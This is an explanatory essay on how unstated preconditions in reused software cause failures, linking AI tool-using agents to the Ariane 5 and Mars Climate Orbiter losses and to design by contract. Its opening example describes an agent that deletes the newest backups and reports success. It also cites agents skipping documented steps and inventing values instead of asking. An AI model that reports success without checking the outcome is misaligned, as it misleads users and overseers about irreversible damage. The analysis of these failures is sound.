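# Unstated preconditions of reused components as a failure mode for tool-using AI agents

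## What a precondition is, and how an agent learns what a tool requires

A precondition is something that must be true before a call to a piece of software for the call to do what the caller expects. Programmers build most software from reused components, such as libraries, commands and APIs (the interfaces through which one program calls another). Every component has preconditions, and its documentation often omits some of them. AI agents, which are language models that pursue a task by calling tools in a loop and reading the results, now chain these components together with little supervision. An agent can make a correctly formed call that violates a precondition it never read about, destroy data and report success.

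Suppose an agent has two tools. `list_files` returns the names of the files in a folder. `prune` takes a list of file names and a number *n*, and deletes every file on the list except the last *n*. A user has a folder of nightly backups, `backup-1` to `backup-12`, and asks the agent to keep only the three newest. The agent calls `list_files`, passes the list to `prune` with the number 3, gets no error, and reports that the three newest backups remain. But `list_files` returns names in alphabetical order, which puts `backup-10`, `backup-11` and `backup-12` straight after `backup-1`. The last three names on the list are `backup-7`, `backup-8` and `backup-9`, so `prune` keeps those and deletes the three newest.

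Neither tool is faulty. `prune` was written for lists that run from oldest to newest, and `list_files` does not guarantee any order. The same two calls would have worked with nine backups in the folder.

### When two calls fit together

The standard notation for this comes from the British computer scientist Tony Hoare. Hoare, in *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming* (1969), observed that a program's results often depend on the values its variables have before it starts, and called the conditions on those values "preconditions of successful use". Programmers now write the relation as a triple, {P} C {Q}. If P is true before the command C runs, and C finishes, then Q is true afterwards. P is the precondition and Q the postcondition. (Hoare's own layout was P{Q}R, with Q for the program.) For the two tools the triples are roughly these:

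```
{the folder exists}
    list_files
{L contains the name of every file in the folder}

{L contains every backup, oldest first}
    prune(L, 3)
{only the three newest backups remain}
```

Hoare's rule of composition joins two triples into one when the postcondition of the first is identical to the precondition of the second. The two are rarely identical in practice, but Hoare's rules of consequence loosen this requirement, because a command that guarantees Q also guarantees anything that follows logically from Q. Suppose {P₁} C₁ {Q₁} and {P₂} C₂ {Q₂} hold, and Q₁ implies P₂. Then {P₁} C₁ {P₂} holds by consequence, and {P₁} C₁; C₂ {Q₂} holds by composition. A chain of two calls is therefore sound if what the first guarantees implies what the second requires.

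Here the implication fails, because a list can contain every name without being in order of age. The chain may still work, as it does with nine backups, but only by luck, because the first tool can return a valid result that breaks the second. Checking types does not help, since both tools use lists of strings.

Hoare noted that the triple guarantees nothing if the program does not finish, so an agent whose call times out cannot rely on Q or conclude that nothing happened. He also listed matters that his 1969 rules did not cover, including files, input and output, and parallel execution. These make up most of what agents use tools for. Q₁ may therefore be true when the first call returns but false by the time the second starts, because another program has changed the folder in between.

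Hoare recommended such assertions as the most rigorous way to document what a subroutine does and when programmers may use it. A contract is both conditions written in a form that a machine can check, and building software around contracts is called design by contract.

### Where the precondition is written, if anywhere

Several things could explain why the agent did not know that `prune` needs its list in order of age, and they call for different remedies.

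The author may not have written the assumption down, or even noticed it, because every list in the author's own tests was in date order. A developer of Hadoop, a system for storing very large files across many machines, described how this happens in a comment under *Information distribution aspects of design methodology* (2016), a blog post about a 1971 paper by the software engineer David Parnas. Hadoop's file system returns its listings in sorted order, although nobody decided that it should and the POSIX standard leaves the order undefined. Other people's programs come to depend on accidents like this, and the Hadoop developers find out when a new release breaks those programs. In one case they shipped a new encrypted output stream and broke HBase, a database whose code relied on several threads being able to write to the old stream at once. The general Java specification did not require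 streams to support this.

The precondition may be documented somewhere the caller does not look. A comment in the source code of `prune` would inform an engineer who opens the file, but not an agent that sees only a one-line description.

A written precondition can also be wrong, often because it is out of date. *The Secret History of Information Hiding* (Parnas, 2002) describes a lunch at Philips around 1970 at which Jan, who was writing a compiler, asked Johan, the database expert, what it really means to open a file. Johan drew the layout of a control block on a napkin, which Jan's team copied and filed in a binder. Months later the layout changed, but Johan had forgotten about the napkin. The compiler team kept using the old layout, and the two products failed when the company put them together. It took some time to find out why.

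Finally, a caller may be given correct, current documentation and ignore it. *Beyond Perfect APIs* (2026), which tests agents on awkward tool rules, includes a smart-light tool whose documentation requires the caller to switch the light on before setting its colour. In the failures the paper analyses, agents running on Claude-4-Sonnet and GPT-OSS-120B consistently left that step out.

A precondition is unstated if it is missing from what the caller reads when making the call. This includes conditions that were never written down, are documented in the wrong place, or have out-of-date descriptions. It does not include conditions that were in the agent's context but that the agent skipped. Better documentation can in principle fix every unstated precondition, but it can't fix skipped ones, so the rate at which agents skip them limits what documentation can achieve.

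### Connections as assumptions

Important links between parts of a program do not show up in the calls. Parnas presented this idea in the 1971 paper and restated it a few years later in *Software Engineering or Methods for the Multi-Person Construction of Multi-Version Programs*, which describes the connections between modules as "the assumptions which the modules make about each other". In most systems, these assumptions go well beyond the calling sequences. Parnas wrote that most people take the connections to be only the points where control passes between modules, the parameters and the shared data, and called this "a highly dangerous oversimplification". Proving a large system correct would require listing what each module guarantees and what it expects of the others, which is Hoare's pair at a larger scale. A programmer can safely change a module only as long as the other modules' assumptions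 about it still hold.

Parnas concluded from this that telling callers more can also do harm. A programmer with too little information cannot write code that works, but one with too much builds on details that will later change, which was the problem with the napkin. Parnas wanted callers to have a precise description of the interface instead of the internals. In a 2016 reply under *Information distribution aspects of design methodology*, Parnas still held that letting other teams see a module's source code does harm. An agent that can read the source of its tools runs the same risk. It may discover that `list_files` happens to sort its output in a convenient way, and rely on that order.

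*Architectural Mismatch* (Garlan, Allen and Ockerbloom, 1995) describes the same problem with larger components, whole software packages. Aesop, a project at Carnegie Mellon University, generated design tools for software architects. The team planned to build most of the groundwork from four existing packages: OBST, an object-oriented database; InterViews, a toolkit for graphical interfaces; SoftBench, a Hewlett-Packard system for broadcasting events between tools; and MIG, which generates the code for calls from one process to another. They had chosen the packages carefully. All four were written in C or C++, worked with the same operating system and compilers, had been used in earlier projects and came with source code. The team estimated that the work would take six months and one person-year. The first prototype took two years and nearly five person-years, and it was so slow that saving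 a diagram of about twenty objects at first took several minutes.

Hardly any of these problems came from a wrong parameter. SoftBench, InterViews and MIG each had its own event loop (the code that waits for an event and then decides what runs next), and the three were incompatible. The team reverse-engineered the InterViews loop to make it check for SoftBench events too, but ran out of time to do the same for MIG. OBST treated any two tools using the same data as conflicting and blocked one of them. Aesop's tools were supposed to delegate work to each other, so the team wrote its own transaction manager. The communication packages carried text or plain C values while the tools used C++ objects, and translating between them on every database call became the worst bottleneck. The build procedures also clashed, because each was designed for a program in which the rest of the code was ordinary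 and did not itself have to be generated.

The packages' developers were "neither lazy, stupid, nor malicious", and the team had used the packages as advertised. Garlan and colleagues attributed nearly all of their difficulties to conflicting, undocumented assumptions about the surrounding system. They noted that good documentation of a data type might list its preconditions, but there was no comparable convention for a requirement like "this package must own the event loop". In a second *Architectural Mismatch* article, Garlan, Allen and Ockerbloom (2009) still found such documentation "impoverished at best". They added that systems had begun to rearrange their parts while running, so mismatches could also arise after deployment. An agent may go further and assemble a new, untried combination of components in every run, and unlike the Aesop team, it may not know when the combination does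 not work.

### How an agent finds out

*Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent as a language model and a harness, which is ordinary code that builds the model's prompt, runs the tools and passes the results back. The harness repeats a cycle of reasoning, acting and observing. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026), a synthesis of 27 papers on how agents fail, traces this cycle to a 2023 design called ReAct and finds that most current agents are still built on it.

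Writing the loop out formally shows where an agent can miss a precondition. *LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations* (Lin, Ning and colleagues, 2025) uses sₜ for the true state of the world at step t, such as which files exist and which servers are running. The agent cannot see sₜ, so it works from a belief bₜ, its picture of the world so far. It forms a plan from bₜ and its goal, then turns the plan into an action aₜ, typically a tool call. The world moves to a new state sₜ₊₁, which depends on sₜ and aₜ. The agent observes only part of this new state and updates its belief to bₜ₊₁.

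A precondition is a statement about the state sₜ, but the agent chooses its action based on its belief bₜ. The agent can therefore violate a precondition in two ways. It may not know that `prune` needs the list sorted by age, or it may know this but wrongly believe that the list is sorted that way.

An agent can learn a precondition most directly from the tool description, which the harness gives the model. The description contains a name, some text, and a schema that lists the parameters with their types and allowed values. Many tools now reach agents through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for describing and calling tools. *Contract2Tool* (2026) argues that the fields in a tool description help a model construct a valid call but do not specify what state the tool requires or produces. The schema of `prune` would require a list of strings and an integer, and the agent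 in the example supplied both.

Training fills some of the gaps, because a model's training data contain manuals for common commands and many scripts that use them. An agent may therefore know a popular tool's quirks without any description. The data contain nothing about a company's private `prune`, so the model has to go by what tools with similar names usually do. Albayaydh and colleagues cite a related habit from a benchmark of vague user requests. When a request lacks a value that the tool needs, models tend to make up a plausible one instead of asking.

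An error message can also reveal a precondition if the component checks for it. The message arrives after the call, which is fine as long as a failed call does no harm. *APIFlow-Bench* (Wan, Nourian and colleagues, 2026) tests how agents use such messages. Each task opens with a failing API call and a truthful hint, for instance that a token has expired and where to get a new one. The benchmark bans hidden requirements: an agent must be able to learn every condition for success from the specification or an error. The researchers reasoned that hidden requirements would penalize a well-calibrated model for correctly concluding that it is stuck and stopping, while a reckless model that guesses would sometimes pass. When they experimented with requirements that an agent could not discover, their reference model's pass rate fell to zero. The ban makes sense for a benchmark, but it means that a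 high score measures how well agents handle preconditions they can discover. Ordinary tools don't guarantee that their preconditions are discoverable, and `prune`, for example, never returns an error.

The remaining option is for the agent to check for itself. Before deleting anything, it could have asked for the dates of the files. But it has to suspect the right fact first, and there are always more facts than anyone can check. Even an agent that has the evidence may not act on it. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, used a language model to annotate 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. In 72% of them, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those runs no agent acted on it. In one of their examples, from a simulated software company, an agent needed an answer from a colleague named Alex Turner. It renamed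 its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else, and spent the remaining 81 turns waiting for a reply, although two of its observations had shown the mistake.

A human engineer has all of these sources and two more, colleagues and a memory of the system. Jan could ask Johan at lunch. Someone who has looked after the backup folder for a year may remember who wrote `prune` and for which script. Developers can give agents substitutes, such as notes from earlier runs or a tool for requesting clarification, like the one in Wan and colleagues' benchmark. But the person who answers a request is likely to be the user, who may know no more about `prune` than the agent does.

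### Thirty calls in a row

Suppose each call has a 2% chance of breaking a hidden precondition (a made-up figure) and the calls are independent. The probability that a run of 30 calls breaks no preconditions is 0.98³⁰, or about 0.55, so about 45% of runs include at least one break. That share is 18% for runs of 10 calls and 87% for runs of 100. To bring it under 10% for runs of 30, the rate per call would have to drop to about 0.35%.

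The breaks may well not be independent. With a 2% chance of a break on each of a run's thirty calls, the share of runs containing at least one break could be anywhere from 2%, if a run's calls either all break or all succeed, to 60%, if no run contains more than one break. Breaks caused by hidden preconditions probably tend to cluster, since an agent that is wrong about the order of listings will go wrong wherever order matters, and an agent whose task never involves a listing will not meet the problem.

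Errors may also make further errors more likely, an effect *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) calls self-conditioning. From a manual reading of annotated runs, it estimates that something like this occurs in roughly 20% of failures on GAIA (questions for a general assistant), 33% on WebShop (online shopping) and 48% on ALFWorld (household tasks), though judging whether a single step was correct is subjective. Self-conditioning affects how many errors follow the first one, but not the chance of the first.

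Measured pass rates do not fit the simple formula either. The 19 models that Wan and colleagues tested passed chains of 20 subtasks 33 percentage points more often than the product of their pass rates on the separate subtasks would predict. Some of this gap comes from the grading, which checks only the final answer, the final state and the earlier states that later steps depend on, so an agent can skip some subtasks and still pass. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of work on long tasks, calls independent compounding "a useful null model, not an empirically confirmed law", and suggests that runs instead split into those that go well and those that derail completely.

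A broken precondition need not ruin the run if the agent notices and can undo the damage. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) attributes failure on long tasks to agents rarely catching or reversing an early mistake, rather than to their making more mistakes than on short tasks. Wang and colleagues' figures are consistent with this. Errors typically entered about a fifth of the way through, and although something flagged a deviation in 31% of the runs, no response ever removed it. However, their sample includes only failed runs, so it leaves out most runs in which an agent repaired its mistake in time, since those would have succeeded. The 45% is therefore a rate of exposure, and how many of those runs end badly depends on what the offending call did, because some damage, such as deleting a backup, can't be undone however soon the agent notices.

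## Ariane 5, 1996: guidance software reused on a different rocket

The European rocket Ariane 5 first flew on 4 June 1996, from Kourou in French Guiana, carrying four research satellites. About 40 seconds after the launch sequence began, it swerved, broke up and exploded. The fault was in guidance software that engineers had reused, almost unchanged, from the previous model, Ariane 4, where it had worked well. The European Space Agency and the French space agency CNES set up an inquiry board under the mathematician Jacques-Louis Lions. The board had the telemetry, the source code and both of the failed guidance computers. With this evidence, *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (Lions, 1996) sets out the chain of events in detail. Hardly anyone has disputed that account since, but people disagree about what would have prevented the loss.

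### Why the alignment routine was still running

Ariane 5 carried two inertial reference units. Each contained gyroscopes, accelerometers and a computer that worked out how fast the rocket was moving and which way it pointed. One unit was active, and the other ran the same software alongside it as a spare. The main computer used the active unit's data to steer the rocket by swivelling the engine nozzles, and would switch to the spare if the active unit failed.

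Before launch, a unit must align itself by finding the vertical from gravity and north from the Earth's rotation. The alignment routine assumes that the rocket is standing still in a known position. Once the rocket moves, the routine treats the motion as sensor error, and its results are meaningless.

The routine nevertheless kept running into the flight, because of a requirement more than ten years old. On Ariane 4, the units entered flight mode at minus 9 seconds in the countdown, and at minus 5 seconds the launcher began operations that took several hours to reset. If the countdown stopped between those two points, the launch team wanted to resume it without a fresh alignment, which took 45 minutes or more and could make them miss a short launch window. The designers therefore let the routine run for 50 seconds after the start of flight mode, long enough for the ground equipment to regain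 full control. The launch team used this feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different countdown and did not need the feature, but the engineers kept it so that the two rockets would have the same software.

One of the routine's results is the horizontal bias, BH, an indicator of how precise the alignment is. It depends on the horizontal velocity that the unit senses. The software calculated BH as a 64-bit floating-point number, a format with an enormous range, and then converted it to a 16-bit signed integer, which has room for only 65,536 different values. The conversion has this precondition:

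```
-32,768 ≤ BH ≤ 32,767
```

In *The Ariane 5 explosion*, Baber (1997) derives the range from the general rule that a value assigned to a variable must be one the variable can hold. If the software scales BH before converting it, the limits apply to the scaled number. Since the routine repeats the conversion as it runs, BH has to stay in range from the start of flight mode until the routine stops 50 seconds later. The precondition of one line of code is therefore also a condition on the rocket's early flight path. Ariane 4 met this condition with an adequate margin. Ariane 5 accelerates faster at first and follows a different trajectory, on which horizontal velocity builds up five times as fast.

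The times below count from the command to ignite the main engine.

| Time (seconds) | Event |
|---|---|
| −3 | The units enter flight mode, and the 50 seconds of continued alignment begin |
| 0 | Command to ignite the main engine |
| about 7 | Lift-off |
| 36.7 | BH exceeds the limit in the spare unit, which shuts down |
| about 36.75 | The active unit shuts down for the same reason |
| 39 | The rocket breaks up and destroys itself |
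| 47 | The alignment routine would have stopped |

When the conversion failed, the processor raised an exception, a signal that interrupts the program. The specification required a unit to respond to any exception by reporting a failure on the data bus, saving the details in memory and shutting down its processor. The unit could not restart in flight, because the rocket's attitude is too difficult to recalculate after a shutdown. The Ariane engineers had designed this response for random hardware faults, which are unlikely to disable both a unit and its spare at the same moment. But the two units ran the same code on the same flight, so the spare had already shut down when the active unit failed.

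The active unit then sent a diagnostic bit pattern. The main computer used it as flight data and swung the nozzles to their limits to correct a deviation that had not happened. The rocket turned more than 20 degrees out of line with the airflow, and the boosters broke away, which triggered the self-destruct system as designed. The steering calculation also had the precondition that the numbers on the bus describe the rocket's attitude, and the output of a unit that had shut down did not meet it.

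### Who knew about the limit

The programmers knew that conversions could overflow, but they did not protect every conversion because they were working to a maximum load of 80% on the unit's computer. They analysed every operation that could raise an exception, found seven variables that put a conversion at risk, and protected four of them. They left the other three, including BH, unprotected because they reasoned that these values were either physically limited or had a large margin of safety. Project partners at several contractual levels agreed to the decision.

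The conclusion about BH was right for Ariane 4, but Lions found no evidence that anyone had used trajectory data to reach it. Nobody had fully analysed what values BH could take once the routine was running in flight.

The source code shows the four protections but contains no explanation for the three omissions. The partners had agreed on the assumption, but the project had so many documents that it was effectively hidden from outside reviewers. An engineer checking whether the unit suited a faster rocket would naturally have looked in its specification, which did not mention any restriction on its use.

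The partners had also agreed to leave the Ariane 5 trajectory out of the unit's requirements and specification. Seeing the danger required knowing both the trajectory and the unit's limit. The supplier therefore lacked the trajectory, while the company responsible for the whole rocket had no specification that stated the limit.

A test could have revealed the mismatch between the software and Ariane 5's trajectory even if nobody had noticed it beforehand. The supplier tested the unit rigorously for environmental conditions, even beyond Ariane 5's requirements, but never with the new countdown and trajectory. Engineers can't reproduce a launch on the ground, but they can mount the unit on a turntable and feed it simulated accelerometer signals. The Lions inquiry board concluded that this would have exposed the fault. The project also simulated many complete Ariane 5 flights, but with software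 models in place of the two units. It had originally planned to include the real units but dropped this in 1992, partly because the electronics could not produce precise enough test signals and the simulation worked in steps of 6 milliseconds while the unit worked in steps of 1. The project also reasoned that the units should count as fully qualified by their own tests. The board accepted the technical arguments but thought it risky to assume that separate tests, or earlier use on Ariane 4, had validated the unit for this rocket. After the accident, engineers reproduced the failure by running the unit's software on a computer with the actual trajectory.

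### Design by contract

Bertrand Meyer, who designed the programming language Eiffel, had been arguing for years that software should state such conditions in the code itself. *Applying "Design by Contract"* (Meyer, 1992) compares calling a routine to hiring a courier in Paris. The customer must hand over a parcel of no more than 5 kg and pay 100 francs, and the courier must deliver it within four hours. If the parcel is too heavy, the courier owes the customer nothing.

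In Eiffel, a routine's precondition goes in a `require` clause and its postcondition in an `ensure` clause. These are the P and Q of Hoare's triples. A class, which defines a kind of object and its routines, can also have an `invariant`, a condition that must be true of every object when it is created and after every call from outside. For example, a store's invariant might be that it never contains more items than its limit. A broken precondition is a bug in the caller, while a broken postcondition is a bug in the routine. The Eiffel tutorial also treats a broken invariant as a bug in the routine.

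In Meyer's method, a condition belongs either in the `require` clause, where the caller is responsible for it, or in an ordinary test inside the routine, but never in both. This differs from the common advice to check everything everywhere, because redundant checks add code that can itself be wrong. The caller does not have to test the condition before each call if something else, such as the previous call's postcondition, guarantees it. Under what Meyer calls the No Hidden Clauses rule, a caller that meets every written requirement is entitled to the result. The `prune` tool from the earlier example breaks this rule because it has an unstated requirement that its list be in date order.

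A compiler option controls whether the program checks its contracts while it runs. By default, the program checks only preconditions, and a violation raises an exception. Another tool extracts the contracts from the code as documentation. Meyer acknowledged that the scheme, like Hoare's rules, does not fully cover cases where several programs run at once.

### Would a contract have saved the rocket?

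Jézéquel and Meyer (1997), in *Design by Contract*, argued that it probably would. They went through the usual diagnoses and rejected them. The project was well organized, and Ada, the programming language, could have caught the exception. They also defended the missing protection. Programmers who have shown that something cannot happen are entitled not to check for it, and the analysis was right for Ariane 4. Their own diagnosis was that the project had reused a module without a precise specification of what it needed. They would have had it begin like this:

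```
convert (horizontal_bias: INTEGER): INTEGER is
    require
        horizontal_bias <= Maximum_bias
```

Such a clause could have helped during testing, with the checks switched on. It could also have helped in flight, although they thought the limits on the computer's workload would probably have ruled this out. They put most weight on review. Any competent quality team, they argued, would have compared each call with the Ariane 4 routine's preconditions and seen at once that the Ariane 5 software did not meet them. They concluded that reuse without a contract is "sheer folly".

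Ken Garlington, who had worked on flight-control software for the F-16 and F-22 fighters, questions in *Critique of "Put it in the contract"* (1997) whether anyone on the project would have written the right precondition. The team considered an overflow improbable, and programmers tend to write assertions for events they think might happen. This objection seems weaker than his others. The team had already singled out seven variables, and Meyer's rule puts any condition that the routine does not handle in the `require` clause. A team that followed the method would therefore have written preconditions for the three variables that this one left unprotected.

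They might not have written them correctly. Garlington noticed that the proposed clause takes an integer, but the failure happened while the software was converting a floating-point number to an integer, so the program would have failed before it reached the check. The clause also has no lower limit. And `Maximum_bias` depends on the scaling. In Garlington's hypothetical example, the software maps a range from −25 to 25 onto the full 16 bits, and the largest Ariane 4 value, 20, becomes 26,214. A programmer who took the maximum from the system specification without checking the scaling could easily write a limit that is too generous. *Put it in the contract* (Jézéquel and Meyer, 1997), another web version of the same article, describes the target as an unsigned integer with a limit of 2¹⁶, twice the real one. These mistakes are easy to correct, but experts in contracts made them when they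 already knew which variable had failed.

Garlington's doubts about the review are more serious. The supplier's reviewers were not responsible for the whole rocket, and the system architects who were might well have preferred documents to source code. A project of this size has thousands of potential problems to review. To evaluate this one, a reviewer would have had to work out the range of BH from the flight profile, through every calculation that leads to it, and the specification did not include the flight profile. Jézéquel and Meyer's reviewer sees the mismatch at once only if he has both the limit and the range. A written limit might have prompted someone to ask for the range, but that person would have been questioning a decision that all the partners had made together.

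The assertion would not have helped in testing. With Ariane 4 data it would have passed. With Ariane 5 data the whole unit would have shut down, which, as Garlington pointed out in a first draft (1997), the test staff would have noticed without any assertion. Switching checks off after testing also adds a risk, because the program that flies then differs slightly from the one the engineers tested. Garlington had documented Ada compilers that produced correct code with the checks on and incorrect code with them off. This conclusion depends on Ariane's software failing visibly, though. A call to `prune` with a badly ordered list produces no error, so an assertion there would reveal a failure that could otherwise go unnoticed.

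In flight, an assertion would have raised an exception, but the unit already raised one and had no safe response to it. Lions recommended that sensors never stop sending their best estimate. Garlington replied that the board had not explained how to calculate one, and that the approach might hide the hardware faults that engineers had designed the shutdown to handle. The objection is fair in general, but here the failing task had no purpose after lift-off, so the unit could have stopped it and carried on navigating. The board also recommended considering confining exceptions to tasks in this way.

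Another weakness of Jézéquel and Meyer's account is that it describes Ariane 5 software calling an Ariane 4 routine. According to the board, the alignment function produced BH, and that function also came from Ariane 4. Both sides of the call were old code that had always worked together, and it was the rocket's motion that broke the contract. The Eiffel tutorial describes an assertion as a condition between two software modules, and explicitly not between a module and an external device. For the condition on BH to be useful here, engineers would have had to carry it from the conversion to the alignment routine and then into the specification of the whole unit, restating it along the way as a limit on horizontal velocity. Lions wanted such a declaration to be mandatory for every mission-critical device, and judged that it would have revealed the conflict with the Ariane 5 trajectory.

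So the argument holds up only in its demand to write the assumption down, and only if the assumption appears where the people who know the trajectory will read it. Peter Ladkin of the University of Bielefeld (1998) reached a similar view. Ladkin classed the failure as a requirements error and found Garlington's critique broadly correct, but still held the programming language partly to blame. A language that made programmers write "no handler" beside each unprotected conversion would have shown the decision to the safety examiners, though they might have skimmed over it. Meyer (2000) later took a position that is easier to defend than the original "probably yes", explaining in a newsgroup post that the point had not been that using Eiffel "would by itself have avoided the bug".

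### Replacing a component and moving one

Contracts also give a precise answer to a related question, when one component can safely take the place of another. The standard statement is by Liskov and Wing, in *A Behavioral Notion of Subtyping* (1994). Anything that a programmer can prove about objects of the original type must also be true of objects of the replacement type. For each operation this comes down to two implications:

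```
precondition of the old   implies   precondition of the new
postcondition of the new  implies   postcondition of the old
```

A replacement must not require more than the original or guarantee less. Meyer's 1992 article calls this rule subcontracting. For example, a courier who has accepted a 4 kg parcel must not pass it to a colleague who can refuse it because of its weight. Liskov and Wing add that the replacement must not raise new kinds of exception, and that it must preserve the original's invariants and any properties that hold over time, such as a container's size limit never changing.

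Two components can have matching parameter types and still not be interchangeable. A stack returns the item that went in last, and a queue returns the one that went in first. Both can have a `put` and a `get` with identical parameters, so a type checker would accept either in place of the other, but a program written for one would probably fail with the other. A stack can replace a bag, though, because a bag is a container whose `get` may return any item, including the latest. Liskov and Wing also explain that 32-bit integers cannot stand in for 64-bit ones because some operations that succeed with the larger type fail with the smaller. The Ariane software had much the same problem when it converted a 64-bit number to a 16-bit integer.

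The rule covers only what the contracts state. A new version of `prune` that sorts the list itself requires less of its input than the old one, so it is a safe replacement. A new version of `list_files` that returns names in a different order also satisfies the rule, since the old one never guaranteed an order, but it will break any script that relies on alphabetical order.

Flight 501 trivially passes the substitution test because the alignment software was unchanged, so its requirements and guarantees were the same as before. Only the rocket and its flight conditions were different. The software is safe on a rocket if that rocket's flight conditions ensure that BH stays within 16 bits while the routine runs. Ariane 4's conditions ensured this, but Ariane 5's did not. Each successful Ariane 4 flight was evidence that the software was safe on Ariane 4 and had no bearing on whether it was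 safe on Ariane 5.

The board presumed that the engineers had kept the routine because they thought it unwise to change software that worked well on Ariane 4. This caution did not help them, because leaving code unchanged prevents the errors a rewrite might introduce but not those caused by using the code where its assumptions no longer hold. A long record of success can also make such reuse look safer than it is.

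The two problems also differ in who can check for them. A component's author can compare an old contract with a new one without knowing who uses the component, but checking a move requires knowledge of the destination, which the author usually lacks. Le Lann focuses on this point in *The Failure of the Satellite launcher Ariane 4.5*. Only someone who knew the design of Ariane 5 could have known that it did not need alignment after lift-off, and the rocket's architects were responsible for telling the software engineers. Le Lann calls this omission the failure's only cause, which goes too far, since protecting the conversion or testing the real unit with the new trajectory would also have prevented the loss. But Le Lann does identify a question that a contract on the conversion would not have raised, namely whether the new rocket needed the call at all.

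AI agents mostly face the problem of reusing something in a different environment from the one where it worked. When an agent runs a familiar command on a company's server, the scripts in its training data show only that the command worked on their authors' machines. To find out whether the company's server meets the same conditions, the agent has to check the server or ask someone who knows.

The next two Ariane 5 flights, 502 and 503, flew successfully with the alignment task switched off after lift-off. The task then ran only while the rocket stood on its launch pad, where it had no horizontal velocity, so the precondition held without any change to the conversion.

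## Mars Climate Orbiter, 1999: a missing unit conversion and what types can check

NASA designed Mars Climate Orbiter to study Martian weather and relay signals for a lander due in December 1999. The spacecraft launched on 11 December 1998 and reached Mars on 23 September 1999, where it fired its engine to enter orbit, passed behind the planet and never made contact again. *Mars Probe Lost Due to Simple Math Error* in the Los Angeles Times put its cost at $125 million. As with Ariane 5, the faulty software came from an earlier mission, but this time engineers had changed one equation, and the new one gave results in the wrong unit.

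### Nine months of small errors

Lockheed Martin Astronautics built the orbiter and operated it from Denver, while the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) in California navigated it. NASA's *Mars Climate Orbiter Mishap Investigation Board Phase I Report* (1999) traces the loss to a data file passed between the two organizations.

The orbiter controlled its orientation with reaction wheels, which are motorized flywheels. Its solar array was asymmetrical, so the pressure of sunlight tended to turn the spacecraft, and the wheels absorbed the resulting momentum. Small thrusters fired periodically to remove that momentum. Each firing also pushed the orbiter slightly off course, which the navigators had to account for. A program on the ground, SM_FORCES, calculated the thrusters' impulse (force multiplied by time) and wrote it to a file. JPL's navigation software used the file to calculate the change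 in the orbiter's velocity. The software needed the impulse in newton-seconds, but SM_FORCES supplied it in pound-force seconds. One pound-force is about 4.45 newtons, so the navigators' model included less than a quarter of each push.

A single error of this kind would hardly have mattered, but the thrusters fired 10 to 14 times as often as the navigators expected. The original plan was to flip the orbiter 180 degrees every day so that the momentum cancelled out. Engineers later decided the flip was unnecessary, and nobody told the navigators what this meant for the trajectory. The error was also hard to detect because navigators measure a spacecraft's speed from the Doppler shift of its radio signal, which shows only motion towards or away from the Earth, and these thrusters pushed mostly at right angles to that line.

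For the first four months, the file had so many format errors that the navigators could not use it. The contractor emailed them about each firing, and they estimated its effect themselves. They began using a corrected file in April 1999, and within a week it was apparent that its figures were too low, but nobody found out why. The navigators discussed the discrepancy by email instead of reporting it in the project's formal anomaly system. Only two people were handling the orbiter's navigation, in an organization flying three missions at once. The navigators also assumed that the orbiter closely resembled its predecessor, Mars Global Surveyor, so they learned only long after launch that it calculated its own velocity changes on board, in the right units, and sent them to Earth. NASA's board thought that comparing those figures early with the tracking data might have exposed the error.

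The last planned course correction, on 15 September, aimed for a closest approach of 226 km above Mars. Over the following week the navigators' estimate fell to 150–170 km, and about an hour before the engine fired, new tracking data lowered it to as little as 110 km. The orbiter could survive down to 80 km. The team discussed an emergency manoeuvre to raise the trajectory but had prepared no procedure for one, and the automatic sequence for entering orbit left no time. A later calculation with the right units gave a closest approach of 57 km. On 27 September, four days after the loss, the navigators met the spacecraft engineers to discuss the discrepancies, and the unit error was discovered two days later.

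### Where the conversion went

A software interface specification required newton-seconds in this file. The famous explanation from JPL's *Mars Climate Orbiter Team Finds Likely Cause of Loss*, that one team used English units and the other metric, makes it sound as if nobody had agreed on a unit. The board found that the developers had not followed the specification and needed more training in its use, but it did not explain how pounds got into the code.

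*The Role of Software in Spacecraft Accidents*, Leveson's comparison of five losses, quotes an explanation from Euler, Jolly and Curtis (2001), who worked on the project. The small-forces software came from Mars Global Surveyor, which used thrusters from the same vendor. The vendor's equation gave its result in English units. The Surveyor team had correctly added the conversion factor of 4.45, but it was buried inside the equation without a clear comment. The orbiter had thrusters of a different size, so its developers replaced the old equation with the vendor's new one and removed the conversion without knowing it was there.

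A conversion factor can be easy to miss once it has been multiplied into another constant. Suppose the vendor's equation for the impulse of a firing that lasts t seconds is 0.2 × t (a made-up figure). A programmer who converts it to metric units and multiplies the constants together writes 0.89 × t, and a reader can't tell from 0.89 that the units were converted.

Leveson also mentions James Oberg's claim in IEEE Spectrum that JPL never specified the units. This is probably wrong. The board cited the specification, and the developers agreed that it required metric units, even though they would have had an excuse if Oberg were right. The story of the buried factor is the developers' account of their own mistake, but it fits the board's findings and explains something the board left open.

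The old equation guaranteed an impulse in newton-seconds, and the new one guaranteed an impulse in pound-force seconds. The swap therefore broke Liskov and Wing's rule that a replacement must guarantee at least as much as the original. Both equations produced ordinary numbers, so the software ran as before. The specification required newton-seconds, but a programmer replacing an equation reads the surrounding code, which did not include that requirement.

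Testing also missed the error. In the acceptance test, the team compared the output file with values worked out by hand, but the hand calculation contained the same mistake. After launch, when the developers were hurrying to repair the file, they tested only whether it could be moved across the file server. Arthur Stephenson, who chaired the board, told a press conference that an end-to-end test would have caught the error. That would be true only if the expected result came from a source without the same mistake, such as the orbiter's onboard software, which had calculated the same quantity correctly.

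### Units as types

Programmers commonly store a quantity such as an impulse as a `float`, a type that covers decimal numbers of every kind. They can also define a separate type for each unit, for example in Python:

```python
from typing import NewType

NewtonSeconds = NewType("NewtonSeconds", float)
PoundForceSeconds = NewType("PoundForceSeconds", float)

def to_newton_seconds(x: PoundForceSeconds) -> NewtonSeconds:
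    return NewtonSeconds(x * 4.448)

def record_firing(impulse: NewtonSeconds) -> None: ...

impulse = PoundForceSeconds(0.8)
record_firing(impulse)                     # rejected
record_firing(to_newton_seconds(impulse))  # accepted
```

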